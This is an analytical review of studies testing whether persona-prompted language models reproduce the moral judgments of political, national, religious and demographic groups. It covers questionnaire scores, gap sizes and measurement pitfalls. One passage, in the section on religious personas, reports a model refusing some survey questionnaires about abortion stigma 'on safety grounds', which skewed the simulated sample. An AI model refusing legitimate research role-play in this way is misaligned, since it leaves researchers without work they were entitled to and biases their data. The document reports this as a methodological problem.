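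Park and colleagues compared the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, with those of 21,933 human liberals and 4,128 human conservatives:

| Concern | Simulated liberals | Simulated conservatives | Human liberals | Human conservatives | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.02 | 3.84 | 3.93 | 3.48 | 0.40 |
| Fairness | 4.33 | 4.26 | 4.04 | 3.44 | 0.12 |
| Loyalty | 2.10 | 2.24 | 2.06 | 3.03 | 0.14 |
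| Authority | 3.36 | 3.34 | 1.88 | 2.81 | −0.02 |
| Purity | 2.88 | 3.07 | 1.44 | 2.88 | 0.13 |

The simulated gaps are much smaller than the human ones, and there is almost no gap on authority. Park and colleagues describe the simulated liberals as right-leaning because their ratings were closer to human conservatives' ratings than to human liberals' on all three distance measures that the researchers tried. On two of the three, the simulated liberals were closest to human moderates.

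"Right-leaning" is only partly accurate, though. The simulated liberals nearly matched human liberals on care and loyalty and were more concerned about fairness. Almost all of the difference between the two groups was on authority and purity, where the simulated liberals scored about one and a half points higher. The model rated nearly everything as relevant, which Park and colleagues acknowledge as a possible explanation. A group that endorses all five concerns resembles conservatives on the MFQ. The result shows that a model can fail to separate political groups, but it is little evidence of how text-davinci-003 would have responded if explicitly told to answer as a liberal.

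### Labels in open models

In *Political Bias in LLMs*, Münker (2025) gave twelve open models, with 7 billion to 176 billion parameters, explicit instructions such as "You are a politically and ethically Conservative." Each model answered the MFQ 50 times under each of three such labels and 50 times with no persona. Münker compared the results with those of liberals, moderates and conservatives in three human samples: the 1,613 participants in Graham and colleagues' first study in 2009, 7,226 Americans and 478 South Koreans.

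On average, liberal personas were 0.67 points from human liberals, and conservative personas were 0.97 points from human conservatives. This difference was larger for the 2009 participants (0.46 and 0.85) than for the Americans (0.78 and 0.95). Larger models were not consistently closer to human answers. Gemma 7B's conservative persona was 0.18 points from the 2009 conservatives, while Llama 3 70B's was 1.36 points away.

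Münker interprets the poorer fit of conservative personas as a left-leaning bias. But these distances have no sign, so they would be just as large if the models had made conservatives too conservative. The example prompt is also flawed because it defines a scale from 0 to 5 but tells the model to reply with a number from 1 to 5. This may have prevented models from strongly disagreeing with anything and raised some scores.

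Most models distinguished conservatives from liberals, even when they portrayed one or both groups inaccurately. By the published distances, all 12 conservative personas were closer to human conservatives than to human liberals in the 2009 sample, and 11 of the 12 liberal personas were closer to human liberals.

### A label compared with a biography

*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (2025) provides the most useful evidence on the size of the gap. Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues gave the agreement statements from Graham and colleagues' 2009 research to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and the open model Wizard-Vicuna 30B. The models answered with no persona, then from the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology, and then as people with short biographies. Each side had 14 biographies, built from traits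 that Pew Research Center surveys associate with liberals or conservatives. One conservative is a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a struggling hardware store in small-town Iowa and went to work straight after high school.

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues pooled the four models and reported how far each average was from those of the unconditioned models and real people. These figures give the gap between the two political sides. On authority, for example, the conservative label lowered the unconditioned score by 0.04 and the liberal label by 1.59, so the simulated gap was 1.55. A plus sign in the table means conservatives scored higher.

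| Concern | Gap among people | Gap with a label | Gap with biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.55 | +0.03 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | −0.67 | −0.14 | −0.32 |
| Loyalty | +0.29 | +0.89 | +1.58 |
| Authority | +0.82 | +1.55 | +2.74 |
| Purity | +1.04 | +1.50 | +2.57 |

The labels widened the gaps on loyalty, authority and purity by factors of about 3.1, 1.9 and 1.4, and the biographies widened them by factors of 5.5, 3.4 and 2.5. But both methods shrank the gap on fairness, and the gap on care disappeared with a label and was half as large as the human gap with a biography.

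With no persona, the models agreed with the statements for all five concerns more than either liberals or conservatives did. The liberal label reduced their agreement on loyalty, authority and purity, which brought all five scores to within 0.3 points of real liberals' scores. The conservative label changed little apart from fairness, and left the simulated conservatives 0.4 to 0.8 points too high on every concern. Because their scores were too high, the gap widened where real conservatives score above liberals and narrowed where they score below. The simulated conservatives therefore endorsed all five concerns, including care, more strongly than real ones did. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulated liberals and conservatives.

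These factors are approximate, partly because the human gaps in the table are narrower than those in Graham and colleagues' published averages for the same statements. Against those averages, the labels widen the gaps on loyalty, authority and purity by factors of only 1.9, 1.3 and 1.1, so they barely exaggerate the gap on purity. The biographies still exaggerate all three gaps, by factors between 1.8 and 3.4. One published figure, for purity with the conservative label, has a minus sign that contradicts the other comparisons, but the calculation of the gaps does not use it. Because the results pool four models, it is also impossible to tell whether all four behaved alike.

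Many of the biographies combine seven or more typical traits, and real people with all those traits may well be more conservative, or more liberal, than the average member of their side. Some of the liberals, such as a company founder in Singapore, do not live in the United States. Part of the wider gap may therefore be a reasonable response to the biographies. To find out how much, researchers would need MFQ scores from real people who match them.

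Partisan detail in a prompt may also widen simulated gaps in political feelings. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) simulated Democrats and Republicans with GPT-4o mini and measured how much warmer they felt towards their own party than towards the other. With the full set of persona statements, this gap was wider than among human respondents in the ANES. Removing the statement that indicated hostility between the parties reduced the gap to the human level, and removing more statements made it too narrow.

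### Direction and size

The evidence suggests that political personas get the direction of moral gaps right, at least on questionnaires. Most models make conservatives more concerned about loyalty, authority and purity than liberals, as they are in real life. Park and colleagues' result weakens this conclusion only slightly, because they did not instruct their model to take a political side. The direction is less reliable for care, where the label in Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' test produced no gap, and it can be completely wrong in specific dilemmas. For example, GPT-4o's choices in the Moral Machine wrongly suggest that progressives prefer to save people of lower status.

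The size of the simulated gap is much less reliable. The gap is too wide in most of these comparisons, but the errors range from a missing gap to one more than five times the real size, and they depend on the concern, the model and the amount of partisan detail in the prompt. Halving every simulated gap would improve some results and make others worse. Nearly all of this evidence on moral judgment comes from models released between 2022 and 2024. However, Bang and colleagues found gap ratios of about 2 on policy opinions, which suggests that newer models still exaggerate party differences.

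An exaggerated simulation of a group can still be useful for correcting misconceptions about that group, but it cannot replace a survey of its members. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) tested chatbots that represented Democrats and Republicans on environmental attitudes. Both chatbots expressed more extreme views than the partisans they represented, but the Republican chatbot was still far more accurate than Democrats' beliefs about Republicans.

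## Nationality and religion

When prompted with political labels, models mostly exaggerate the moral differences between groups. With country labels, they more often understate these differences, giving people around the world more similar morals than surveys find. Researchers have hardly begun to compare simulated religious believers with real ones.

### Estimates of the average citizen

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison with human data. The team includes Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari, who led the work on the MFQ and the MFQ-2. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the human answers to the MFQ-2 came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, weighted to match each country's population by age and sex. The researchers asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o,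 how the average person in each country would answer the same items on the same 1-to-5 scale. They asked each question ten times and collected 103,680 responses. With 36 items and 48 countries, that is 17,280 responses per model, so the total implies six model versions or settings.

The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated those of people in non-Western countries, such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates of care and authority tended to be too high for Western countries, while their estimates of equality and purity were too low for most countries, especially less Westernised ones.

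The team measured overall error as the straight-line distance across all six concerns, much as Kim and colleagues did for the nine Moral Machine preferences. For example, an error of half a point on every concern gives a distance of √(6 × 0.5²) = 1.22. This error was largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

Errors in these directions probably shrink the differences between countries. In the 19-nation survey by Atari and colleagues, the six concerns average 4.18 in Egypt and 3.33 in Ireland, a gap of 0.85. As a hypothetical example, if a model put Ireland 0.2 too high and Egypt 0.3 too low, the gap would fall to 0.35.

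The models had to predict people's answers, so their wrong predictions are errors even though the MFQ-2 does not measure purity in quite the same way in every country. But this difference in measurement makes it unclear what the models got wrong. They may underestimate how much Moroccans care about purity, for example, or how readily Moroccans choose the top of the scale.

To check whether English was the problem, Zewail and colleagues surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and asked the models the questions in those languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. The team also replaced the MFQ-2 with Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, such as helping family, returning favours and being brave. Compared with human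 data from 63 countries in 29 languages, the models' estimates were again very far off for non-Western populations, so the pattern doesn't depend on one questionnaire. The team also tested Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

The main weakness is the human sample, which came from the internet and may over-represent educated people with international connections. If such people hold less traditional views than their compatriots, the true national averages for purity are higher than the sample's, and the models underestimate them by more than it appears.

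These models described a population rather than playing a member of it. Meister and colleagues found that models state a group's opinions more accurately than they simulate them, so a model could estimate Nigeria's average correctly and still answer unlike Nigerians when told to be one. An estimate of the average also doesn't show how much Nigerians disagree. The results are best compared with people's guesses about a "typical conservative", which were also wrong in predictable ways.

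### Models in the role of a citizen

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) had six open models answer the MFQ-2 under a short persona prompt that named one of the 19 nations in Atari and colleagues' survey, 50 times for each nation. The table gives the distance between the simulated and real answers for six of the nations, with lower numbers meaning a closer match.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral 7B | Mistral 123B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
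|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.62 | 1.26 | 4.79 | 0.35 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| Nigeria | 0.86 | 1.19 | 3.74 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Mexico | 1.83 | 2.08 | 4.30 | 1.45 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| France | 1.38 | 1.51 | 3.74 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Ireland | 2.51 | 2.53 | 3.32 | 1.33 | 0.66 | 1.39 |
| Japan | 3.84 | 4.34 | 1.71 | 2.82 | 1.92 | 3.19 |
| Average of all 19 | 1.64 | 2.01 | 3.49 | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.14 |

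Münker describes these figures as mean absolute differences, but seven of the 114 published distances are above 4, the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5. They may be straight-line distances across the six concerns. Until that is clear, the figures are safer for ranking than for judging the size of an error.

Five of the models were furthest from the human answers for Japan, where people score lowest. Mistral 7B was closest for Japan and furthest for Egypt, where people score high. One would expect this pattern if each model scored about the same for every country, with the five models scoring high and Mistral 7B scoring low.

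Münker concludes that the models represent Western countries better than non-Western ones, but the published distances give little support for this. They average 1.57 for the five European countries and 1.42 for the five African ones, and the African countries come out closer in four of the six models. This pattern also differs from what Zewail and colleagues found. A likely explanation is that a model endorsing nearly everything, whatever the country, will roughly match populations that also endorse nearly everything. Which region is represented worst then depends on the model and the prompt, and a good score for Egypt may have little to do with what the model knows about Egypt.

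Münker also tested whether the country name changed the models' answers, and reports that the simulated countries were often statistically indistinguishable. The published significance values support this only for Mistral 7B, whose answers differed significantly between countries on 2 of the 36 items. Answers differed significantly on 34 items for Qwen2.5 7B, 33 for Qwen2.5 72B, 32 for Mistral 123B and 21 for each Llama model. So most of the models did respond to the country, though with 50 runs per country even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

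In everyday disputes, nationality seems to matter less than politics. When Liu and colleagues analysed their personas' judgments by moral foundation, ideology had clear effects, but at least some of the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Personas can also describe a culture's values without relying on a country name. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* combined ten variables from the World Values Survey, such as religiosity, national pride and trust in other people, in all 93,312 possible ways. The open model gpt-oss-20B wrote a short biography for each combination, and the personas answered 36 questions from the same survey. The model also chose each persona's continent, level of education, and urban or rural home so that the researchers could compare it with a matching human group.

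Similarity to the matching human groups averaged 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match, and ranged from 0.63 to 0.84 across groups. An even spread over the answer options can also score well on measures of this type, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a close match. The questions cover values in general, so the figure doesn't measure moral judgment specifically.

The personas also answered the MFQ-2, this time with no human answers for comparison. Their scores can still be compared with the national averages from Atari and colleagues, and the scores for two concerns look wrong. One is care, which was high in every group of personas. The lowest-scoring group in the published breakdown, personas with the most materialist values, averaged 4.14, while people average 3.77 in Mexico and 3.03 in Japan. The researchers call care comparatively "culturally invariant", which is true of their personas,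 but the human averages differ substantially between countries.

Equality scores were low in every group. The highest-scoring group averaged 2.76, and only 4.4% of its members reached a score of 4. In Egypt the average is 3.56 with a standard deviation of 0.94, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about 32% of Egyptians reach 4. The personas don't represent any real population, because they include every combination of values and count rare ones as much as common ones. Such a set should still include plenty of people who resemble the average Egyptian, but few of the personas do on equality. GPT models also underestimated equality when Zewail and colleagues had them estimate national averages.

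### Naming the country or using its language

To get answers like those Moroccans give, a researcher could also ask the question in Arabic without mentioning Morocco. Texts in a language reflect some of the values of the people who write in it, so the language alone might move the model's answers towards those values.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o mini. They used 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart about whether acts such as tax evasion, abortion or political violence are justifiable. The model received each question in the wording and language used in each country's survey, with no persona and no mention of the country. It answered ten times per language. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of interviews.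 The weights for Nigeria were 55% English, 28% Hausa, 14% Yoruba and 3% Igbo.

The answers did change with the language, though languages from the same family did not reliably produce similar answers. The match with human averages was best for English-speaking and Western European countries and weaker elsewhere. Western and non-Western countries moved closer together than they are in the surveys, while distances within each of these two groups stayed about the same or grew slightly. The errors varied by topic:

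| Topic | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Benefit fraud, fare-dodging, tax evasion, bribery | Condemned them almost everywhere, more strictly than people do |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Stayed near Western levels in every language |
| Suicide, prostitution, death penalty | Accepted them more than people outside the West do |
| Political violence | Accepted it more than people do, with larger differences between countries |

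For the second row, Vicario and colleagues state at one point that the model was more restrictive than people outside the West. Their other findings imply that it was less restrictive, because it stayed near the levels of Western respondents, who are the most accepting of these acts.

The last row is an exception to the general narrowing. People in all the surveyed countries largely reject political violence, but some of the model's answers went past the middle of the scale. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model interprets the phrase differently depending on the language version, and that this affects its answers.

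Language is a limited substitute for nationality because many countries share one. In this design, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia all get the same simulated answers, and most Spanish-speaking countries share another set. Kenya's answers are 86% the same as Australia's because 86% of the Kenyan interviews were in English. Even a model that perfectly captured each language's moral outlook could not separate these populations.

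Naming the country avoids this problem and often helps. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an evaluation across 107 countries in which prompting for a culture reduced the model's bias for about 71–81% of them. But the name may work by evoking the country's reputation. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) points out that people tend to agree about a nation's character but still be wrong about its average traits. A model could learn the same shared belief from their writing. If a country's name evokes a single belief like this, adding the name to a prompt should change the answers a lot, and adding further details about the person should change them little.

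*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested Chinese and American models on the MFQ-2 and questions from the World Values Survey, in both languages and with personas from both countries. The models' answers were generally closer to those of American respondents than to those of Chinese respondents. Prompting the models in Chinese reduced this tilt, as did telling them they were from China. On the MFQ-2, both language and persona worked better when they matched the model's country of origin. For example, a Chinese persona moved Chinese models towards Chinese respondents more readily than it moved American models.

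A model's answers can move away from an American default without reproducing another population's moral judgments. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models with native speakers who had judged dilemmas in their own languages and completed the MFQ-2. The models' judgments shifted with the language, but the links between moral values and judgments matched those of the native speakers only in some cases. Poor translation can't explain the mismatch, because the dilemmas and human answers were native to each language.

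### How high correlations fit with large errors

In other research, models appear much better informed about moral views around the world. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) tested 20 models on 19 topics in 55 countries from the World Values Survey. The prompt told the model to recall a country's norms on a topic, reason about whether people there find the act acceptable, and give a score from −1 to 1. Like Zewail and colleagues, they asked the model to describe a culture rather than play one of its members.

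Claude 3 Opus's scores correlated with the survey averages at 0.90, and GPT-4o's at 0.89. GPT-4o was also among the models that Zewail and colleagues found inaccurate, so the two studies' results can't differ only because one used better models.

Much of the explanation is that Mohammadi and colleagues calculated each correlation over all 1,045 combinations of country and topic. A model can therefore do well by knowing how topics differ, even if it knows little about how countries differ. An invented example with two countries and a ten-point scale of justifiability shows how far this can go:

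| Act | People in country A | People in country B | Model's estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a bribe | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cheating on taxes | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Abortion | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Divorce | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

The model gives identical answers for both countries, so it misses the three-point gaps on abortion and divorce. Its correlation with the human averages doesn't reveal this failure, since it is still 0.87 overall and 0.98 within country B alone.

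In general, if a model gives every country the worldwide average for each topic, its correlation is

r = √(share of the variance that lies between topics)

In the example, that share is 75%, and √0.75 = 0.87. If the share in the real survey were 81%, a model that treated all 55 countries alike would reach a correlation of 0.90. Mohammadi and colleagues do not report the share, so it is unclear how much of the best models' correlation reflects knowledge about particular countries. Comparing the models' scores with the worldwide average for each topic would answer this.

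A correlation also doesn't measure errors in the overall level, which Zewail and colleagues did measure. In *EvalMORAAL*, the three models with the highest correlations were off by about 0.31 on homosexuality and 0.32 on abortion, or about 1.4 points each on the survey's original ten-point scale. The largest error, about 1.8 points, was on political violence, a topic on which GPT-4o mini also did poorly in the multilingual test.

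In both bodies of research, the models matched Western regions more closely than others. Averaged over the 20 models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. Some of this difference may come from the measure itself. Where people condemn most of the listed acts, their ratings vary less between topics, so an error of a given size lowers the correlation more. Mohammadi and colleagues also counted "don't know" and refusals as neutral answers, which makes a country where many people avoid a sensitive question look more tolerant than it is. Comparing the average error for each region, in points on the scale, would be fairer.

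### Religious personas

Religion should be a good test of persona prompts because real religious groups differ so much on purity that a failure would be easy to see.

Very few studies compare religious personas with the moral judgments of real believers. One of them, the Moral Machine test by Kim and colleagues, could not show whether its religious labels helped. Other evidence either lacks a human comparison or concerns something other than moral judgment.

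*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* does not compare its moral scores with human ones. Religiosity accounted for purity scores better than any other variable in all three models it tested. In the main results, purity averaged 2.55 for personas who considered religion "not at all important", 2.69 for "not very important" and 4.09 for "quite important". The share of personas scoring at least 4 rose from 4% in the second group to 71% in the third. The direction agrees with the human data, but the sudden jump suggests that the model sorts people into religious and non-religious and gives each type its own attitude to purity. Human scores for the same categories would show whether real people are divided so sharply.

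A religious label can also push answers in the wrong direction. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), which covers policy opinions, Catholics in a Pew survey were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income. When the prompts included religion, seven models reversed the difference. The familiar image of religious Americans as more conservative matches the direction of the survey result, so exaggerating that image would not produce the reversal.

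*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) found that models playing real participants reproduced their initial confidence in religious and scientific claims. The participants became less confident in a religious belief when an expert they trusted called its mechanism "a mystery", but the models playing them did not. Someone using simulated believers to test a moral argument could likewise get the wrong reactions, even after checking that their initial opinions matched those of real believers.

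Models sometimes refuse to answer as religious personas. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) simulated a survey about abortion stigma with 627 personas, and one model refused some of the questionnaires on safety grounds. The refusals affected 52 of the 122 very religious personas (43%), 32 of the 409 somewhat religious ones (8%) and 23 of the 96 non-religious ones (24%). They were also much more common for teenagers and people with little education, so religion may not have been the cause. Discarding every affected persona would have reduced the very religious from 19% of the sample to 13%, on a subject where their views are especially relevant.

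Researchers have collected religious role-play on a larger scale, but not to measure its accuracy. ZeMKI's *Multi-model Interreligious Roleplay Archive* (2026) contains 960 answers to a religious question from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, playing six Christian and six Muslim theological personas. The answers could show how models portray different schools of theology, but theologians don't represent ordinary believers well.

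The World Values Survey and the 2020 ANES already contain the human data for a better test. The ANES records both religion and views on abortion law, and *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) uses it in studying simulated opinions. The test would have to compare religious groups within countries, because a "Muslim" persona that matched the mostly Arab Muslims in Atari and colleagues' data might be reproducing Arab opinion. For example, comparing simulated and real Muslims and Christians in Nigeria would help separate religion from nationality.

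## Age, gender, race and education: weak or misdirected shifts

Political labels usually push a model's moral judgments further apart than those of real partisans. Labels for age, gender, race and education more often barely change the judgments, or move them away from those of the group in the prompt. In the Moral Machine, for example, GPT-4o's judgments differed more between political personas than between old and young or male and female ones, although real people differed more by age and gender than by politics.

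A small shift in a model's answers may be accurate, because men and women, or people aged 35 and 45, differ little on most moral questions. To tell whether it is accurate or too weak, researchers need human answers labeled with the same demographic details, and few datasets of moral judgments include those details.

### A doctor who reports fraud

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested five models with a story about a hospital physician who bills a health insurer for services that patients never received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or informs the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Participants rate 12 possible motives, such as wanting to help others or to humiliate them, and 16 character traits, such as honesty, on scales from 1 to 6.

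The human ratings came from two samples of 125 and 742 people in earlier research. Each model answered 1,600 times, each time as someone from Germany with a stated age and gender, and sometimes as a student. Wu and Dreher drew these attributes at random to resemble the human samples, which let them estimate the effect of age. The table shows how much the motive ratings changed when the persona was 15.7 years older, the difference in average age between the two human samples.

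| Model | Duty | Helping others | Self-interest | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.09 | +0.08 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.07 | +0.22 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.01 | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The largest change is 0.22 points, and the other 19 are all below 0.1. Being a student changed no motive rating by more than 0.18 points. The story mattered far more, with the models' ratings for duty rising by 0.6 to 5 points when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

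These figures measure how sensitive the models are to age. Their accuracy can't be checked because the published human data do not include each participant's age or gender. The true effect may be small. If Zakharin and Bates's composite of moral concerns rises steadily with age, it increases by about 0.2 standard deviations over 15.7 years. People's ratings of Dr Bauer's motives have a standard deviation of roughly one point, so a similar age effect would be about 0.2 points. Compared with that estimate, Llama's shift on helping others is about the right size and the other shifts are too small. But age may not affect judgments of whistleblowers in the way it affects general moral concerns.

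The older human sample rated duty 0.34 points lower than the younger one. With matching personas and story wording, the models' ratings changed by between −0.06 and +0.07. However, the researchers recruited the two human samples and introduced the story to them in different ways, so age may not explain the human difference.

The models' overall error was much larger than any of these effects. Their average ratings were typically 1.1 to 1.4 points away from the human averages, partly because they rated Dr Bauer as more helpful and less hostile than people did. Even reproducing the age effect perfectly would leave most of that error.

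### Inertia in earlier models

*Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024) found similar resistance in an earlier generation of models. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, the MFQ and a questionnaire on personal values such as tradition and security. Each model answered as 200 random personas with 11 attributes, including sex, age, income, education, ethnic group, religion and country.

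On average, about 60% of the answers fell on one option of the six-point scale. Lee and colleagues called this "inertia" and measured it with an index:

I = 1 − H / log₂ 6

H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread. The index is 1 if every persona gives the same answer and 0 if the answers split evenly over the six options. For steerability, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the answers with and without personas, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical. These are the averages for the MFQ:

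| Concern | Inertia | Steerability | Answers on the top two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 90.6% |
| Care | 0.46 | 0.29 | 88.5% |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68.1% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66.0% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 61.9% |

In Lee and colleagues' study, personas had less effect on care and fairness than on the other three moral concerns. A faithful simulation should show some of this difference, since among real people religious affiliation, for example, explains far more of the variation in purity than in care. But Lee and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they could not tell whether the personas changed the models' answers too little.

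They also tried three separate sets of 200 personas. The average answers to the questions correlated at about 0.99 between the sets, which they took as evidence that the answers reflected the model more than the personas. That inference is weak, because three large random samples of real people would also produce nearly identical averages, however much the individuals disagreed.

Lee and colleagues estimated the effects of single attributes on ten personal values in three models. Religion made a difference of up to 1.42 standard deviations on tradition, while the persona's sex made a difference of at most 0.17, on universalism, which they treat as the counterpart of care and fairness. On the MFQ, real women score up to half a standard deviation higher than men on care, so the simulated difference looks too small. The comparison is only suggestive because the questionnaires differ and the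 study reports the size of the sex effect but not its direction.

### Everyday disputes

Liu and colleagues gave their personas 131 disputes that had sharply divided human judges, so demographic labels should have had plenty of room to shift the verdicts. The blame scale runs from 1 (the narrator is clearly at fault) to 5 (the other people are), and the human average for every dispute was 3. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 with no persona. Demographic labels changed how much GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick blamed the narrator, but every demographic group of personas in all three models still averaged below 3, on the side of blaming the narrator.

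Older personas blamed the narrator slightly more than younger ones, and male personas more than female or non-binary ones. Social class had no significant effect. Liu and colleagues cite research in which older adults judged accidental harm more severely, which matches the direction of the age effect. But with 500 personas and 131 disputes, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

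Among the moral concerns behind the verdicts, female personas put more weight on care and male personas on authority, as in Zakharin and Bates's human data. But at least some of the effects of age on these concerns were non-significant. Real people aged 20 and 60 differ by about half a standard deviation on Zakharin and Bates's composite, so a simulation with no age effect would miss a real difference.

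Russo and colleagues used personas to test whether models disagree with the AmITheAsshole forum because their answers reflect a different mix of people from the forum's. For each of 1,618 disputes, they collected as many model verdicts as there were human ones and measured the error as the difference between the shares that found the behaviour acceptable. If 60% of commenters and 85% of model runs accepted it, the error would be 0.25.

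The personas with inferred attributes were based on earlier research that had scored Reddit's forums from −1 to 1 for age, gender and partisanship. Each commenter's score for an attribute was the average of their forums' scores, weighted by the number of comments they had made in each forum. Someone with 30 comments in a forum that scores 0.5 for age and 10 comments in one that scores −0.3 would get (30 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.3)/40 = 0.30. The prompt included this number and an explanation of the scale.

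| Error (lower is better) | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no persona | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Random age and gender | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Inferred age, gender and partisanship | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Ten models combined, no persona | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Neither set of personas did better than GPT-4o mini alone at temperature 1. At temperature 0, a model with no persona gives practically the same verdict every time, so it can't reproduce a split among commenters. Personas should help most at this setting because they are almost the only source of variation, but the errors with personas were still about the same as those of GPT-4o mini alone.

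Russo and colleagues do not say which model was given the personas, so it is unclear whether the personas improved its accuracy. If it was GPT-4o mini, they made its verdicts less accurate at temperature 1. If it was a weaker model such as Llama 3 70B, whose error without a persona was 0.31, they may have helped. Either way, most of the error remained with a more realistic mix of ages and genders.

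### Ratings of offensive, polite and intimate texts

Occhipinti and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on whether personas bring a model's judgments closer to those of the groups they describe. They used 43,402 ratings from 971 people of known gender, age, race and education, who rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of work emails or the intimacy of tweets. None of these is a moral judgment, although offensiveness comes close.

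The 23 open models, 11 base and 12 instruction-tuned, came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families and had 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model rated the texts with no persona, with a one-attribute persona and with a two-attribute persona. The similarity score is based on the earth mover's distance, and a drop of 0.01 means that an extra 4% of the ratings would have to move by one point to match the group's.

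With no persona, the models matched some groups better than others. The instruction-tuned models were closer to White raters than to Black raters by 0.047 on average, and the base models by 0.089. Some of this gap arose because the data contained more ratings per text from White people. When each group had one rating per text, the gap shrank but remained in every instruction-tuned model. The models' closeness to men and to women differed by less than 0.01.

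Adding a persona improved the average match for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. The average change across these 12 models was almost zero, but the effect differed by group. The match improved for White people, men, people with a college degree and people with at most a high-school education. It worsened for Black people, Asian people, women and people with a graduate degree. No age group showed a reliable change.

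Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that personas help majority groups and harm minority groups. This fits the results for race well but not those for education, where personas helped people with little education and harmed those with the most. The gain for college graduates disappeared when the researchers checked only whether the model's most likely answer matched the group's most common one.

Personas lowered the match mostly on offensiveness, by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for both Asian raters and women, and 0.087 for Black women. The drop for Black women means that an extra 35% of the ratings would have to move by one point to match. On politeness, personas did not lower the match for women or any racial minority.

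### Correct gaps and poor matches

A worse match does not necessarily mean that the model got the difference between groups wrong. Occhipinti and colleagues report how far each group's average rating was from the average of all raters, and how far each persona moved the models' average. Subtracting one group's figure from another's gives approximate gaps on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Gap | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
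|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness, Asian minus White | +0.015 | +0.039 | +0.036 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness, Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Politeness, women minus men | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.011 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
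| Intimacy, Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

The models sometimes exaggerated the differences between groups and sometimes reversed them. On offensiveness, the instruction-tuned models overstated the gap between Black and White raters by half, while the base models reproduced it almost exactly. The instruction-tuned models also rated comments as more offensive when prompted to answer as women than as men, although real men and women hardly differed. On politeness, both kinds of model reversed the gap between Black and White raters. On intimacy, the instruction-tuned models roughly matched the gap between Black and White raters but reversed the gap between Asian and White raters.

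The Black persona moved offensiveness ratings in the right direction but made them match Black raters' ratings less well. It raised the instruction-tuned models' average by 0.080, while Black raters were only 0.052 above the overall human average. The models' ratings were already above the human ones, and the persona widened the gap. Across all models and profiles, the more a persona raised the offensiveness ratings, the more the match worsened, with a correlation of −0.93.

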